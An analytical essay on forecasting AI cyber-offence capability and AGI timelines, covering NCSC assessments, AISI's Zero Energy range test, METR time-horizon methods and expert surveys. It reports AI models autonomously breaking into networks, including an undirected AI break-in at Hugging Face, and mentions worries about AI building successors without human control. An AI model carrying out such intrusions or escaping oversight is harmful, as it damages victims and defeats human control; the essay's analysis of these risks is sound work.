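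The December result is harder to dismiss. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier network, but the new one, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the test and that one of the new models solved it the first time it was used.

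Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network was small and that there were still no people or AI responding to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Yet he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attacker can choose a victim with no security team, so the lack of defenders in the test only partly justifies the 2025 forecast.

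The strongest evidence against the forecast was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which no person had directed. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as an AI model completing every stage of an attack by itself "in the real world". The consultancy wants the United States to speed up its work on AI for cyber offence and defence, so it has reasons to prefer a dramatic interpretation, but the reports by OpenAI and METR support the basic facts.

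Whether the event the NCSC forecast had happened depends on what "attack" means. The NCSC was assessing what hostile states and criminals would do, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test. If the forecast was about what was technically possible, the event or something very close to it had happened, but if it was about hostile use, the question was still open in July.

A single break-in without a person in the loop would refute the unqualified claim that skilled attackers will be needed, but not a 30% forecast, since about three in ten events given that probability should happen. Judging whether events the NCSC calls "unlikely" happen more often than they should would require a collection of its forecasts.

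Other news from late 2026 is consistent with the 2025 assessment. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The drafters had rated it "almost certain" that AI would make attacks more frequent. A person may direct every step of an AI-assisted attack, so the November figures are weak evidence about full automation. Better detection may also explain some of the rise.

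### How much a doubling time matters

AISI's trend can still affect the forecast indirectly. Suppose that in May 2025 an analyst gave a 30% chance of a fully automated attack over the 32 months to the end of 2027. If the risk was the same each month, eleven months without such an attack would have lowered the estimate to 21% by April 2026. But an analyst who expected AI to improve would have put most of the risk near the end of the period. If the monthly risk doubled every eight months, the same eleven months would have lowered the estimate only to 27%.

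Suppose the analyst was right about the risk in the first month, about 0.2%, but the monthly risk actually doubled every 4.7 months. The chance for the whole period would then be 79% instead of 30%.

These results show how sensitive a long-range forecast can be to a growth rate. AISI recalculated its 4.7-month figure leaving out one model at a time and got values from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Across that range alone, the chance in this example would fall from 93% to 71%. These percentages are not estimates of the real danger, because nobody has shown that the risk of an attack grows in step with the length of task a model can complete.

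A change in the trend can therefore justify a bigger revision than most single incidents, but only if the change is real. In May, AISI was unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. By December it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, which is weaker than having evidence that the trend will continue.

Public discussion of the measurements left out much of the uncertainty. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which systems could build themselves without human control. ITPro traces his comments to AISI's research and quotes the cyber doubling times. Those figures come from hacking problems that take between a few minutes and twelve hours. They are some evidence that models can work for longer without help, but AI designing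 its own successors is a different event and needs a separate forecast.

### Was the forecast amended?

The NCSC has not added a correction to its May 2025 text. In autumn 2026 it published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, which officials should now use for the agency's current judgement. The new summary does not mention full automation, so readers have to compare the two texts to see whether the earlier judgement of "unlikely" has changed.

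Because the new forecast window ends a year later, the drafters could have used the same word in both documents even if they had become less worried, and they might have moved up one step on the scale only to account for the added year.

Other NCSC judgements from the same autumn concern different events. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency considers AI highly likely to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, it also thinks criminals or others are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by that year. The "highly likely" and "unlikely" judgements could both be right, because a criminal could write malware with AI's help and then run the attack by hand.

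The December test prompted a quicker response. Haigh's post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), appeared at the same time as AISI's results and served as a bridging note for organisations that need to protect themselves. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a blog post by fromIT, which sells security services, reports the NCSC's view that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. That includes the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025. One more sentence in Haigh's post could have made this clear: "Our 2025 judgement that fully automated attacks were unlikely to 2027 no longer stands; see our new assessment."

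### How METR's time horizon works

AISI's cyber measure resembles a better-known one for software. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR gives models a set of tasks, most of them in programming, and records which ones they complete. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form,

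chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *b* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives a time horizon for any other success rate. If *b* is 1 and the 50% time horizon is four hours, the 80% time horizon is one hour.

A four-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person four hours. It does not mean that the model can work for four hours, and the model may finish such a task in ten minutes. Nor does it mean that the model can replace someone for half a day, since most jobs include work that is harder to specify and check than these tasks.

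#### The revisions of January and March 2026

On 29 January 2026 METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, a new version of its method with a larger set of tasks, including about twice as many long ones. In the new table, the 50% time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and corrected a calculation error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

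A 20% correction would lower a figure of 320 minutes to 256. If the next model, tested after the correction, scored 300, someone with the January table would see a fall from 320 to 300, even though the newer model is better by 44 minutes.

Converting a correction to a measured time horizon into days of progress helps show how much it matters. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut is equivalent to about 29 days of progress. That hardly matters to a forecast for 2035, but it could determine whether a model appears ahead of or behind the trend.

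The best way to separate a change in AI from a change in method is to compare the scores of a model that METR tested both before and after the method changed. The model is the same, so any difference in its score comes from the method or from chance. If every old model's score drops by a similar amount in a new table, the drop is not evidence that progress has slowed.

The starting date has a larger effect. In the January table, METR used the same set of results to give a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A news report that "the doubling time has fallen from seven months to three" could reflect an acceleration two years ago or a change in starting date.

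AISI has also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, using the 80% success rate and models from late 2024 onward. At that rate the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with seventeenfold at METR's doubling time of 89 days. Anyone who uses such a trend in a forecast has to choose between the two rates, and that choice can change the forecast more than anything that happened in the past month.

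#### Too few long tasks

A test cannot show the upper limit of a model's ability if the model passes every task. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If such tasks were independent, a model with a true success rate of 61% would still pass all six about one time in twenty. The result is compatible with a model that fails more than a third of long tasks and with one that almost never fails. This is why AISI's published intervals for the latest models extend so far above its central estimates.

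There are also doubts about how long these tasks take. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it timed few people on the six longest tasks. If those six would take most experts five hours rather than ten, the models' scores at the top of the scale are too high.

METR has the same difficulty. In May 2026 it estimated that Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The reliable score for a much better model might therefore be no higher, and progress would appear to have stopped. The first model measured on harder tasks might then look like a sudden leap.

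Test conditions can produce jumps as well. AISI limits its task-length tests to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. Its network simulations allow up to 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit. If AISI raised a limit, an unchanged model could seem to improve. A model might also improve without a new name, as Mythos Preview did between April and May, when AISI received a later version.

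Reports of a single test can differ too. The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours as the time GPT-6.2 Astra took to solve Zero Energy, while Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours. One figure may be for a different model or a single run. Neither is directly comparable with a time horizon, because they measure how long the AI took, while a time horizon measures how long a person would take.

### Two forecasts of advanced AI

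Measurements like these feed into forecasts of when AI will match or outperform people at most work. Two of the most closely followed forecasts seem far apart. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects very capable AI within years and revises its forecasts every quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of experts. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047.

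| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI developer | AI is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Method | A model based on METR's trend, adjusted by its builders' own judgement | The median answer of the panel |
| New figures | Every quarter | After each survey |

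AI systems could write excellent code long before they could work well as barristers or head teachers. So a forecast of an early date for the first need not conflict with a forecast of a late date for the second.

The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gives a median chance of 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until later. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people. A newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and overstates the panel's confidence.

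Even so, different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI that can do all the coding would speed up AI research, and that the remaining abilities would follow fairly soon. Someone who accepts an early date for automated coding but still gives 2050 for AGI has to believe that the rest will take decades. The two forecasts therefore disagree about the time between automated coding and AGI, which the headline dates alone don't show.

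#### Where the revisions come from

The AI Futures Project's dates depend directly on the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to automate coding when its time horizon reaches about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. Getting there from 16 hours requires seven doublings, which would take 49 months at seven months each or 28 months at four months each. In their April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which gives 28 to 32 months in this example.

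A change in one number can therefore move the forecast by almost two years. Some of that shift would be justified if AI models had really improved faster, and some might come from METR's new task set. The forecaster can find out how much each contributed by running the old forecasting model on the new data and the new forecasting model on the old data. A quarterly forecast that reports these two results separately is much easier to use than one that gives only the new date.

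A panel's median forecast may move because its members respond to new models, interpret the definition differently or are not the same people who answered last time. The median can also stay still while opinion changes, for example if the members who gave the latest dates move them earlier but still place them after the median. Publishing the full spread of answers and following the same people from one survey to the next would reveal most of this. Researchers can also apply economists' tests of past forecast revisions to long series of forecasts from the same person.

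### Why the forecasts disagree

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that different definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. Forecasters may be predicting the date of a technical ability, its use across the economy, or the transformation of society that might follow.

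The way a question is framed can greatly change the forecast. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but adoption alone seems unlikely to take 69 years. The respondents probably didn't answer both questions from a single consistent picture of the future. Sarma and colleagues report that a change of wording can shift dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

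The first date had moved 13 years closer since a similar survey a year earlier, and the second had moved 48 years closer. Wording alone can produce a change of 13 years, so a reader has to check that the two surveys asked identical questions before attributing that revision to progress in AI.

Researchers answered the survey in 2023, but a journal published it in October 2025, and the RAND review cited it in early 2026 as the most recent large survey of experts. When they answered, none of the respondents had seen the models that AISI and METR measured in 2026. Much of the gap between the survey's estimate of 2047 and a 2026 forecast may therefore come from the three years between the two.

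Forecasters still disagree when they share definitions and information. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They group the causes under three questions: whether present methods can produce AGI at all if developers keep adding computing power, how fast businesses and governments would put it to use, and how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. The AI Futures Project and the institute's panel seem to differ most on the last question.

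New measurements inform some of these questions more than others. A rising time horizon is evidence that current methods are still working, but it provides little evidence about adoption. Figures on employment and business use would be better evidence for that. Someone who expects slow adoption could accept all of METR's results and reasonably keep the same forecast of economic change.

Surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but by less than it would if the methods were fully independent, because the people who answer surveys, bet on platforms and build models read the same benchmark results. An error in a widely read chart could shift all three forecasts.

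Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used AI models to draft most of the review, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it. This is another reason to check any figure that a decision depends on against the original surveys.

They advise planning for several possible futures instead of arguing over a precise date, and agreeing in advance on events that would force a reassessment. They suggest two: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. These would work as indicators, and forecasters could use conditional trees to estimate how far each should move a forecast. But METR's current tasks are too short to detect the first. Evaluators would have to build and time much longer tasks before the event, or it could happen without anyone being able to confirm it.

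### Does a good short-range record help?

Accuracy about the near future may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts did equally well on the near-term questions but disagreed widely about the rest of the century. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

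The institute's follow-up also found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about the long run.

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. If the two figures came from rival theories of AI progress, the result would favour the experts' theory by a likelihood ratio of 3.7.

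That is a substantial update on how fast AI is improving at mathematics. It cannot be applied directly to the risk of extinction, which also depends on whether developers can control their systems and how governments respond. A superforecaster who estimated 0.38% mainly because they expected slow progress should raise that estimate considerably, but one who expected people to keep control of even very capable AI has less reason to change. The institute would have to ask forecasters which of these they believed, because the headline figures do not include their reasons.

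The lack of an overall relationship is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 38 questions settled by mid-2025, on subjects as different as AI and energy, give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and long-range worry is 0.3, but three-quarters of the variation in people's scores is luck. Researchers would then expect to see a correlation of only 0.15. With the tournament's 169 superforecasters and experts, chance alone could produce a correlation of that size when there is no real link, or hide a link that exists.

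An official who has to use a figure for extinction now could keep both medians and check whether the decision would change between 0.38% and 3%. For many precautions, the decision would be the same. When it differs, the most useful new evidence is about control, and another year of time-horizon measurements will provide very little of that.
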